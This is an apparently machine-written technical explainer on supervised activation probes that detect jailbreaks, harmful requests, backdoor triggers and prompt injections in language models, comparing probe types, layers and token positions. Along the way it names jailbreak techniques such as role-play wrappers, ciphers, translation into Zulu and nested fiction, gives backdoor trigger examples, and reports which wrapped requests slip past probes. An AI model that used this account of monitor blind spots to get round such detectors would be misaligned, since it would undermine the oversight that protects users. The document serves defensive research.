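# Supervised probes on model activations for detecting jailbreaks and harmful inputs, and their need for labelled anomalous data

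## What a probe reads, and what it is asked to tell apart

An activation probe is a small classifier that works on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, instead of on its text. The probe takes some of these numbers and returns a score, and a high score marks the prompt as one to block, log or examine more closely. Developers fit probes to catch requests for help with weapons or hacking, jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals), and prompts containing a secret phrase that switches on behaviour someone has planted in the model. Google and Anthropic have both built probes into their models' safeguards.

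These probes are supervised, which means they learn from labelled examples of both ordinary inputs and the kind they should catch. Ordinary examples are easy to collect because any chat service produces them constantly. Examples of the other kind are rare in real traffic, and the developer has none for an attack that nobody has invented yet or a secret phrase known only to the person who planted it.

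### From a prompt to a vector

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up the word "river" from earlier in the sentence. Its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, then transforms each position's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer's step like this, leaving out a rescaling operation:

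h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms. Each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it, which is why, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), researchers call the running vector for each token a "residual stream". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

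Here, an activation is the state of that running vector for one token at one layer. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta used in many probe experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore produces 640 activations, and a probe's designer must choose among them. Attention in these models uses only the current token and earlier ones, so only activations at the last token can carry information about the whole prompt.

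### The linear probe

The method comes from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier at every layer of image networks to learn what the middle layers contribute. Each classifier had to predict the image's class from that layer's activations alone. They called the classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many locations, because a probe measures the network without influencing it. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

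That result is possible because deeper layers put information already present into a form that a very simple rule can use, even though they add no new information about the picture. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file shown as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains everything in the photograph, but nobody could read it in time to act on it.

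For a yes-or-no question the simple rule is

s = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and s measures how far h lies along it. The detector flags whatever lies beyond some threshold.

Whether a single direction is enough depends on how the model encodes the property. According to the linear representation hypothesis, directions are the natural units of a model's representations. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear probes on many models and concepts as evidence for a weak version of the hypothesis, but they also list many counterexamples and treat it as a useful approximation in some settings. They also warn that an accurate probe shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations. The model may not use that property, and the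 probe may have learned something that is only correlated with the label. The first problem hardly matters for a detector, but the second matters a good deal, because if every harmful prompt in the training set happens to be short and imperative, a probe can score well by detecting short imperatives.

Linear probes are attractive because they need little compute. On Llama-2-7B, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters and needs about four thousand multiplications per token, against some seven billion for the model itself. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe is the only added computation, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads every prompt. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*,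 using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises running costs by about 25%. Their linear probes added virtually nothing to running costs and performed about as well as a small dedicated classifier, 2% of the size of the model it guarded.

### Generic and anomalous inputs

A generic input is an ordinary input that the model is meant to handle, and an anomalous input is one that the detector should flag. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), a paper on detecting behaviour that someone has added to a model by further training, uses both words but gives "anomalous" a narrower meaning. There it refers to the part of the training data that induces unexpected behaviour, such as examples that taught the model to obey a secret phrase, and to test inputs that match that part. The paper explicitly distinguishes these from test inputs that are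 merely unlike the training data.

The wider sense used here needs the same caution, because strange and anomalous are different properties. A question about sheep-farming in Old Norse is strange but generic. A polite, well-spelled request for a nerve agent recipe looks like any other chemistry question, yet it is anomalous. Some generic inputs also resemble attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls them pseudo-malicious prompts and gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The overlap is worse in computer security, which Kramár and colleagues chose for their probes partly because harmful prompts there are so similar to valuable requests from people defending their own systems.

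### Four targets under one name

Papers on "jailbreak detection" use at least four different target labels, and a probe fitted to one may be wrong when judged by another.

The label can describe what the user wants. Cunningham and colleagues present their work as jailbreak detection, but their roughly 70,000 training prompts divide into harmless prompts and attempts to get information about building bioweapons. Many of the harmful prompts are disguised by a cipher or a jailbreak template, but the label depends only on the request, so the target is a harmful request.

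The label can instead describe the method. A jailbreak attempt is a prompt built to make a model answer something its developers trained it to refuse, whether or not it works. Even this label is not always easy to assign. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could recognise jailbreak attempts from only the user's side of each conversation. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of them, and 78.0% once its instructions included a taxonomy of techniques.

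A third target is the successful jailbreak, which can be labelled only by running the model and grading its answer. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) labelled 10,800 attempts this way, covering 35 attack methods, on five open models. They trained probes to predict success from the activation at the prompt's last token. The median success rate across methods was between 2% and 26%, depending on the model, so most of these prompts count as jailbreak attempts but not as successes. The success label also depends on which model receives the prompt. One attack worked more than 90% of the time on the Mistral model, but no attack worked more than 14% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B.

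Jailbreak success has no settled definition either. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), early studies counted any response that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) requires a relevant answer with detailed and accurate guidance. Kirch and colleagues took their labels from an automatic grader called HarmBench, which agreed well with human judgements in their own checks. But in *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined 40 responses that HarmBench had marked as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm.

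The last target is a prompt with a backdoor trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) describe how an attacker plants a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a rare word or phrase with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model then behaves normally until the phrase appears. They tested triggers including "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024". The label depends on whether the trigger is present, whatever the rest of the prompt asks for.

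Four prompts are enough to make the labels disagree. The model in the last row has a backdoor that switches off its refusals.

| Prompt and outcome | Harmful request | Jailbreak attempt | Successful jailbreak | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request for bomb-making instructions; the model refuses | yes | no | no | no |
| The same request inside a role-play script that forbids refusals; the model still refuses | yes | yes | no | no |
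| The same request in Zulu; the model gives full instructions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A question about the structure of an atom, with the trigger word in front; the model answers it correctly | no | no | no | yes |

A probe that flags only the first three rows classifies every row correctly if its task is to detect harmful requests. If the task is to detect successful jailbreaks, two of those flags are false alarms, and if it is to detect triggers, every row is classified wrongly.

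Harmfulness and refusal can also be told apart in the activations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Activations at the first position contained a direction that tracks whether the request is harmful, while those at the second grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal intact. A probe that has learned to predict refusals would presumably miss those jailbreaks, while one that has learned to detect harmfulness has a fair chance of catching them. *HARC* (2026) adds that the two directions separate only in certain layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

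The harmfulness signal is less dependable when a model has a backdoor. Li and colleagues planted triggers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and tracked the activations of harmful prompts containing the trigger. At layer 1 these activations lay close to those of other harmful prompts. By layers 11 and 21 they had moved towards those of benign prompts, and deep in the network they were more similar to those of benign prompts than to those of harmful prompts without the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tested a different poisoned model on 313 harmful prompts and 313 harmless ones of similar wording, and found that separating harmful from harmless prompts was a poor proxy for separating prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. These two experiments suggest that labels for harmful requests, though much easier to get, cannot simply replace labels for an unknown trigger.

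### Scoring a detector

Suppose a probe for harmful requests has scored ten prompts, five anomalous and five generic. The scores are invented.

| Score | Prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | A shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for | generic |
| 0.93 | A request for a phishing email | anomalous |
| 0.90 | A request for bomb-making instructions in a role-play script | anomalous |
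| 0.84 | A plain request for bomb-making instructions | anomalous |
| 0.71 | A request for stolen card numbers | anomalous |
| 0.52 | A question about Harry Potter's criminal record | generic |
| 0.40 | A request for bomb-making instructions in Zulu | anomalous |
| 0.21 | A request to repair a spreadsheet formula | generic |
| 0.12 | A question about the structure of an atom | generic |
| 0.05 | A request for a lentil soup recipe | generic |

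The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of generic inputs that it flags. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector flags the top five rows, which contain four of the five anomalous prompts (a TPR of 0.8) and one of the five generic prompts (an FPR of 0.2). At a threshold of 0.3, it also flags the anomalous Zulu prompt and the generic Harry Potter prompt, which raises the TPR to 1.0 and the FPR to 0.4.

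AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen generic one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The table gives 25 pairs of one anomalous and one generic prompt. The anomalous prompt scores lower in six of them, five with the shopkeeper prompt and one that pairs the Zulu prompt with the Harry Potter prompt. It scores higher in the other 19, so the AUROC is 19/25, or 0.76.

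An operator who could tolerate no false alarms would have to set the threshold above the shopkeeper's 0.97 and would then catch nothing, even though the AUROC would still be 0.76. Real detectors have a milder version of this problem. Tehabsim and colleagues fitted a linear probe to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts and tested it on twelve families of jailbreaks. Its AUROC averaged 0.950 across the families, but its TPR averaged 0.363 when the threshold was set to flag about 1% of real users' harmless prompts. They interpret this TPR as the share of attack prompts detected, not as harm prevented, because their manual audit found that automatic harm labels did not reliably track actionable harm.

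Estimating an FPR requires only ordinary traffic, but estimating a TPR or an AUROC requires labelled anomalous inputs, as does fitting the probe. A TPR or an AUROC therefore describes the detector's performance only on the kinds of attack that the tester collected.

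## Fitting the classifier: difference of means, logistic regression and small networks

Fitting a linear probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b from labelled activations. The developer runs each labelled prompt through the model, keeps one activation h per prompt, and applies one of the procedures below. The simplest, difference of means, uses only the average activation of each class. Logistic regression and discriminant analysis also account for how widely the activations scatter around those averages, and small networks are not limited to a single direction.

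### Subtracting two averages

The difference-of-means probe, or DiffMean, takes three steps. Average the activations of the anomalous prompts to get μ₁, average those of the generic prompts to get μ₀, and subtract:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

A difference-of-means probe scores a new prompt as w · h, where h is the prompt's activation vector and w is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how language models represent true and false statements. Fitting it requires no loss minimisation or tuning.

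Some papers describe the same probe in terms of distance. Their detector measures how far h lies from each average and picks the nearer one. The difference between the two squared distances is

‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2w · h + ‖μ₀‖² − ‖μ₁‖²

The right-hand side depends on h only through w · h, so this "cluster" probe is DiffMean with the threshold halfway between the two averages.

### Minimising a classification loss

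Logistic regression converts the score into a probability that the prompt is anomalous:

p(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

With y = 1 for anomalous prompts and y = 0 for generic ones, an optimiser then searches for the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ [y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))] + λ‖w‖²

The sum over the n training prompts is the cross-entropy loss. An anomalous prompt adds 0.11 to it if the probe gives the prompt a 0.9 probability of being anomalous, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1, so the prompts that the current weights classify worst have the most influence on the fit.

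The last term, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small. An activation has thousands of coordinates, and when there are fewer labelled prompts than coordinates, some w will nearly always separate the training set perfectly. Scaling up that w always lowers the rest of the loss, so without the penalty the weights would keep growing during training. Their direction would approach the one that leaves the widest gap between the closest examples of the two classes. With a very large penalty, the weights shrink almost to zero and their direction approaches μ₁ − μ₀, the direction DiffMean uses.

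*When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) gives a typical recipe for a probe to detect both ordinary jailbreaks and requests that are dangerous only when a machine physically carries them out. It rescales each coordinate to mean zero and variance one, fits a penalised logistic regression with C = 1.0 (in this software, a larger C means a weaker penalty), and flags any input with a probability of at least 0.5.

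### Correcting for spread

DiffMean ignores how much the activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, corrects for it. Subtract from each activation the average of its own class, compute the covariance matrix Σ of what remains, and multiply the mean difference by the inverse of that matrix:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record which coordinates rise and fall together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which prompts of the same class differ widely.

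A two-coordinate example shows how much this can help. Generic prompts average (0, 0) and anomalous prompts average (2, 1). Both groups are normally distributed, with uncorrelated coordinates whose standard deviations are 2 and 0.5.

DiffMean gives w = (2, 1). It puts twice as much weight on the first coordinate because the averages are twice as far apart there. But the groups are only one standard deviation apart on the first coordinate and two on the second. A generic prompt at (5, 0), which is unusual but not extreme, scores 10 under DiffMean, twice the score of the average anomalous prompt. Discriminant analysis gives w = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), and the same prompt scores 2.5, half the score of the average anomalous prompt.

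The separation of any direction w is the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

separation = w · (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(wᵀΣw)

The separation is 5/√16.25 = 1.24 for DiffMean and 5/√5 = 2.24 for the corrected direction. For normal distributions, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2) and the TPR at a 1% FPR is Φ(separation − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

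| Direction | w | Separation | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | (2, 1) | 1.24 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Discriminant analysis | (0.5, 4) | 2.24 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

DiffMean would have done better here if it had ignored the first coordinate. The correction raises the AUROC by 0.13 and more than triples the number of attacks the detector catches at a 1% false positive rate.

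### When the three methods agree

Logistic regression, given enough data, finds the same direction as discriminant analysis in this example. Write down the normal density of each class and take the logarithm of their ratio. Each density contributes a squared term, −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h, and because the two classes share one covariance matrix, these terms cancel. What remains is linear in h:

log [P(anomalous | h) / P(generic | h)] = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

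The true probability is therefore exactly σ(w · h + b) with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Logistic regression fits functions of this form, and the average cross-entropy is lowest at the true probabilities, so the fit recovers the discriminant direction. Marks and Tegmark prove a version of this. With equal numbers of both classes, b in the example is −2.5. The average anomalous prompt then gets a probability of 0.92, and the awkward generic prompt at (5, 0) gets 0.5.

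DiffMean gives the same direction as the other two methods when the spread is the same in every direction, since Σ⁻¹ then only rescales the mean difference. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) describes DiffMean as this special case of discriminant analysis. The three methods also agree whenever the mean difference lies along a principal axis of the scatter, as it would in the example if the anomalous average were (2, 0). Rescaling the coordinates before subtracting the averages also helps, and raises DiffMean's separation in the example to 2.19. However, rescaling cannot remove correlations between coordinates, and real activations have many.

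Real activations bring another difficulty. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and when the training prompts are fewer than the coordinates it has no inverse at all. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use a standard remedy, which is to add a constant to the diagonal before inverting:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Increasing λ weakens the correction for spread, so this direction approaches DiffMean. In the example, setting λ to 2.125, the average variance per coordinate, gives a separation of 1.57, which is between the values at the two extremes.

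### Which linear probe detects better

Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole range between DiffMean and the corrected direction on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Their data were answers to trick questions, labelled true or false, and restaurant and shop reviews, labelled positive or negative. In all six combinations of model and task, detection was best when λ was close to the average within-class variance. The AUROC on held-out texts was then 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for plain DiffMean. The average variance was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma model, so a value of λ that suits one is useless in the other. The same is true of the penalty in logistic regression unless the activations are rescaled.

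*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found no statistically significant difference between difference of means (DiffMean) and logistic regression. It tested detectors for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained it, and about 72 test texts, including some that used a related word in another sense. On balanced test sets, DiffMean reached a mean AUROC of 0.942 and logistic regression 0.940. The ranking changed between layers in Gemma-2-9B, where DiffMean led by 0.955 to 0.933 at layer 20 and trailed by 0.921 to 0.942 at layer 31.

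The most likely reason for the disagreement is the data. A language model wrote the positive texts in *AxBench* to contain the concept, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. When a concept moves the average this far, correcting for spread improves little. True and false answers to the same question share most of their words, while the questions vary widely, so that data is much closer to the two-coordinate example. No experiment has isolated this factor, but disguised harmful requests look more like the true and false answers than the *AxBench* texts.

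The correction for spread can also hurt, because Σ describes how the training prompts vary, and later prompts may vary differently. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They fitted truth probes on easy questions with the name Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They scored each method by how much it recovered of the AUROC gap between a probe that followed Bob's errors and one that followed the truth. DiffMean recovered 69%, logistic regression 68% and discriminant analysis 60%.

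Marks and Tegmark allowed for the same problem by applying Σ⁻¹ only to held-out statements from the dataset they had trained on and using the plain mean difference everywhere else. Averaged over the other datasets, plain DiffMean was less accurate than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and about as accurate in the 13- and 70-billion versions. Their stronger argument for DiffMean is that pushing activations along its direction usually changed the model's true-or-false answers more than pushing along the logistic regression direction did. That is useful for steering the model's behaviour, but a detector only has to rank prompts.

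All of these comparisons concern truth, sentiment or miscellaneous concepts, and there is less evidence on harmful content. von Rütte and colleagues took toxic and harmless user prompts and paired each with a complying reply and a refusing one. The probes had to classify whether each reply was appropriate, meaning that it refused a toxic request or complied with a harmless one. With 512 balanced examples, a quarter of them used for testing, logistic regression was clearly the best of three linear probes, reaching about 90% accuracy on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 85% on a Mistral model. DiffMean may have been at a particular disadvantage because both classes contain toxic and harmless prompts as well as refusals and compliance, so the most obvious differences largely cancel out when each class is averaged.

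He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, come closest to the present task. They took harmful requests from a standard collection and had GPT-4 turn each into a safe twin, so that "how to steal personal information" became "how to protect personal information". On 400 such prompts, with 30% for testing, they compared three probes at the last token:

- a linear classifier with weights fitted to the labels
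- the cluster probe, which is DiffMean under another name
- a PCA probe, which takes the direction of greatest variation in the activations, whatever the labels, and puts its threshold midway between the medians of the two classes

From about layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat onwards, all three methods were close to 99% accurate, with the linear classifier slightly ahead. That lead is weak evidence that the linear classifier is better, because the test set had only about 120 prompts and each was worth 0.8 percentage points. The PCA probe's success was due more to the data than to the method. Every harmful prompt had a nearly identical safe twin, so harmfulness accounted for much of the variation. In *AxBench*, where much else varied too, PCA had a mean AUROC of only 0.652.

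He and colleagues also checked which words each direction makes the model more likely to produce. One end of the cluster probe's direction gave "Sure" and "certain", and the other gave "cannot" and "Sorry". The linear classifier's direction gave few readable words. A DiffMean probe fitted on plain harmful prompts therefore seems to measure, at least in part, whether the model is about to refuse, which is what a jailbreak suppresses. The trained probes had near-perfect test accuracy, but when they were run on seven kinds of jailbreak, three kinds (ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception, which hide the request in a table, a coding task or nested fiction) looked safe at every layer of the same model.

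### Small networks

A network with one hidden layer replaces the single direction with several:

s = v · g(Wh + c) + b

Each row of the matrix W is a separate direction, and the vector c shifts the resulting scores. The function g is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and v adds up the results. A second hidden layer repeats the step. The developer fits all the weights together, usually with the same cross-entropy loss.

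Such a network can draw boundaries that no single direction can. Suppose that generic prompts lie near 0 on some coordinate, half of the anomalous prompts lie near +3, and the other half lie near −3, as might happen if two attack families push activations in opposite directions. The two class averages coincide, so DiffMean gives no direction, and no other weighting of that coordinate beats an AUROC of 0.5. Two hidden units, one for positive values and one for negative values, are enough to separate the classes completely. Curved boundaries also matter when the classes have different covariance matrices, because the squared terms in the log ratio then don't cancel.

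The extra computation is a weak reason to avoid small networks, so the choice should depend on whether their extra parameters catch more attacks. The network in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reads Llama-3-8B's activations through hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. It has about 264,000 parameters, against 4,097 for a linear probe, and needs roughly 530,000 arithmetic operations per token. A linear probe that reads every layer at once needs only somewhat fewer operations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's account of a newer version of its safeguards, gives a figure of about 377,000 per token for such a probe on a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and treats that as effectively zero.

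With plenty of labels, they catch slightly more harmful prompts. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a network, a bilinear probe and a polynomial probe on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them adversarial. The bilinear probe scores products of pairs of coordinates. The polynomial probe starts from a trained linear probe, freezes it, and adds higher-order terms one power at a time, from squared terms up to the fifth power. All the probes used the average activation over the prompt's tokens. The figures below are F1 scores, which combine the TPR with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, averaged over five training runs.

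| Model | Linear | Bilinear | Network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

On the separate test set, the network beat the linear probe on three of the four models, by half a point on average. Its average lead was 1.3 points on validation prompts, which were a random slice of the training collection. Both kinds of probe scored 9 to 14 points lower on the test set than on validation prompts, so the choice between them seems minor by comparison. The averages may hide larger gains, though, because the polynomial probe was up to 10% more accurate than the linear one for certain categories of harm.

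Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found one case where a network helps and one where it does not. They trained a support vector machine (which fits the boundary with the widest margin), a logistic regression and a network with 100 hidden units on activations from Gemma-3-4B. All three separated harmful from harmless prompts with 99.0% accuracy. They then replaced the harmful words with innocent ones but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. All three classifiers labelled most of these prompts harmful, with accuracy between 23% and 30%. When the sentence structure was changed too, the network correctly classified 90.2% of the prompts as harmless and the support vector machine 82.7%.

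More hidden units could hardly have prevented the bread mistake, because harmful content and a certain way of phrasing instructions always appeared together in the training data. To learn to distinguish them, the classifier would need examples where one appears without the other.

Linear probes outperformed small networks on a related task. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests whether probes can detect that a model has read prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or document. Across four layers, linear probes had a mean AUROC of 0.964 on strictly held-out data, with a minimum of 0.948. Networks with a shortcut around the hidden layer averaged 0.897, with a minimum of 0.810. Ordinary networks ranged from 0.892 to 0.947, so even the best of them did worse than the worst linear probe. However,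 all the probes were trained with the same learning rate and ten passes over the data, and the networks might have done better with different settings.

Networks are also less predictable to train. The penalised loss of logistic regression has a single lowest point, which any competent optimiser will find. A network's loss has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the network's random starting values. Kramár and colleagues found that results for Google's probes varied widely between starting points, especially for non-linear probes. They trained many copies and kept one that did well on validation data, and the copies chosen this way also did better on separate test data. Researchers who train each probe only once can easily mistake the effect of a favourable starting point for a better design.

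High scores reported for networks on their own are hard to interpret for the same reason as the 99% in *JailbreakLens*. The multi-turn jailbreak study reports a test accuracy of 0.997 for its two-layer network, but it split its data at random, so the test and training examples came from the same sources. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a much larger network, with six layers and more than 12 million parameters, on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Its F1 score was 99.1 on one collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but 83.5 and 82.7 on two other safety datasets. This 16-point spread is more than ten times the largest gap between the linear probe and the network on WildGuardMix.

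The case for a network is therefore strongest when a developer has tens of thousands of varied labelled attacks and can do many training runs. Oldfield and colleagues did not test their probes on small training sets, but they expect networks and polynomials to need stronger penalties there to avoid overfitting. A developer with a few dozen examples of a new attack has better reason to start with DiffMean or a well-penalised logistic regression.

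## From many tokens to one score: choosing the layer, the position and the pooling

Each of these classifiers takes one vector per prompt, but a language model computes one for every token at every layer. The developer has to choose which layers and tokens to read and how to combine the results into a single score. These choices can matter more than the type of classifier. When Google's researchers changed how a linear probe combined its token scores, the share of attacks the probe missed in very long prompts fell from 99% to 2%, but the share of long harmless prompts it flagged rose from 0.5% to 14%.

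### Which layer to read

A probe fitted at one layer is generally useless at another, because the same concept can lie along different directions in different layers, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *NeuroBreak* (2025). Developers therefore fit a separate probe at each candidate layer and compare the results.

Very early layers are usually a poor choice. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared probes at layers 8 and 16. The layer-16 probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, while the layer-8 probe scored 0.643. The layer-8 probe was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart (0.866), so it was largely detecting topic.

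Probes commonly read activations from the middle of the model by default. Kramár and colleagues read Gemini's activations halfway through the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the probe on most of the training data and testing it on the rest. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly, so a neighbouring layer would have done about as well.

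The default of using the middle layer can still be wrong for a particular model. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes on applications that were absent from their training data. The middle layer was the best choice for three of six models. Its AUROC was 0.04 below the best layer's in two others, and 0.08 below in Qwen3.5, because that model's best layers came early. Cross-validation may not reveal this, since it finds the layer that works best on the kinds of attack the developer has already labelled.

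A detector can also combine several layers. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which looks for deception by the model rather than harmful inputs, fits an independent linear probe at each of six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) first combines the tokens within each layer and then combines the layers, using either a fixed rule or learned weights. Using more layers takes more storage if activations are saved to disk for training, as Kramár and colleagues did to try many probe designs quickly.

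Within a layer, probes can be fitted to the separate outputs of the attention and MLP modules as well as to the residual stream. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes on these module outputs beat residual-stream probes by 7% to 12% on prompts about chemical weapons and similar topics, measured by a version of AUROC that uses a logarithmic scale.

### Reading a single token

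The simplest rule is to score the last token and ignore the rest:

S = w · h_n + b

where h_n is the activation at the last of the prompt's n tokens. In a chat model, "last" has two possible meanings, because the software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer should begin. The last token of the message and the last formatting token have both "seen" the entire request.

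*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a harmfulness signal at the end of the message and a refusal signal at the end of the formatting that follows. To check that the two were different, the researchers added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

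They then built a detector called Latent Guard on the harmfulness signal. At each layer ℓ it compares the activation with the average harmful activation μ⁺ and the average harmless one μ⁻, and it averages the result over all layers:

S = average over ℓ of [cos(h_ℓ, μ⁺_ℓ) − cos(h_ℓ, μ⁻_ℓ)]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested both positions on 15 models, using prompts that one model refused and another answered. On such prompts, a score can match both models' decisions only if it depends on what each model is about to do, and not on the request alone. Their measure of this match is 0 for a score that is the same for all models and about 0.45 for each model's own probability of opening with a refusal. Latent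 Guard's formula came to 0.04 at the end of the message and 0.23 at the end of the formatting, which supports the separation between the two positions.

However, the harmfulness signal was a weak detector in a test on 2,248 requests reworded to mislead, such as harmful requests with a respectable justification and harmless ones with alarming words. Mishra and colleagues set each threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. Applied at the end of the message, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts, fewer than the 32% that the model refused on its own. The same formula caught 44% when applied at the end of the formatting.

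The probe with that higher figure, at the end of the formatting, mostly measures how inclined the model is to refuse, so it picks up hesitant or partial refusals but cannot catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer. Training a linear probe there on more harmful and harmless examples made it worse, because the extra labels moved it away from the refusal signal that made it useful. With 100 examples per class, it caught 8 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did, but with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer.

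The harmfulness and refusal signals are also often correlated. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) built a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other, and both gave much higher readings for requests the model refused than for requests it answered. Reading activations at the end of the message makes a probe less dependent on the model's decision to refuse, but does not guarantee that the probe will detect harmful requests the model answers.

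### Why the last token misses wrapped requests

Many jailbreaks wrap a harmful request in a role-play script or other misleading text. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested whether a last-token probe still detects the request. The probes came from SafeSwitch, a system that uses a probe to decide whether to activate a separate refusal module. They were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts but no jailbreaks. Doda tested them on new harmful requests, on the same requests inside jailbreak templates, and on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

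| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
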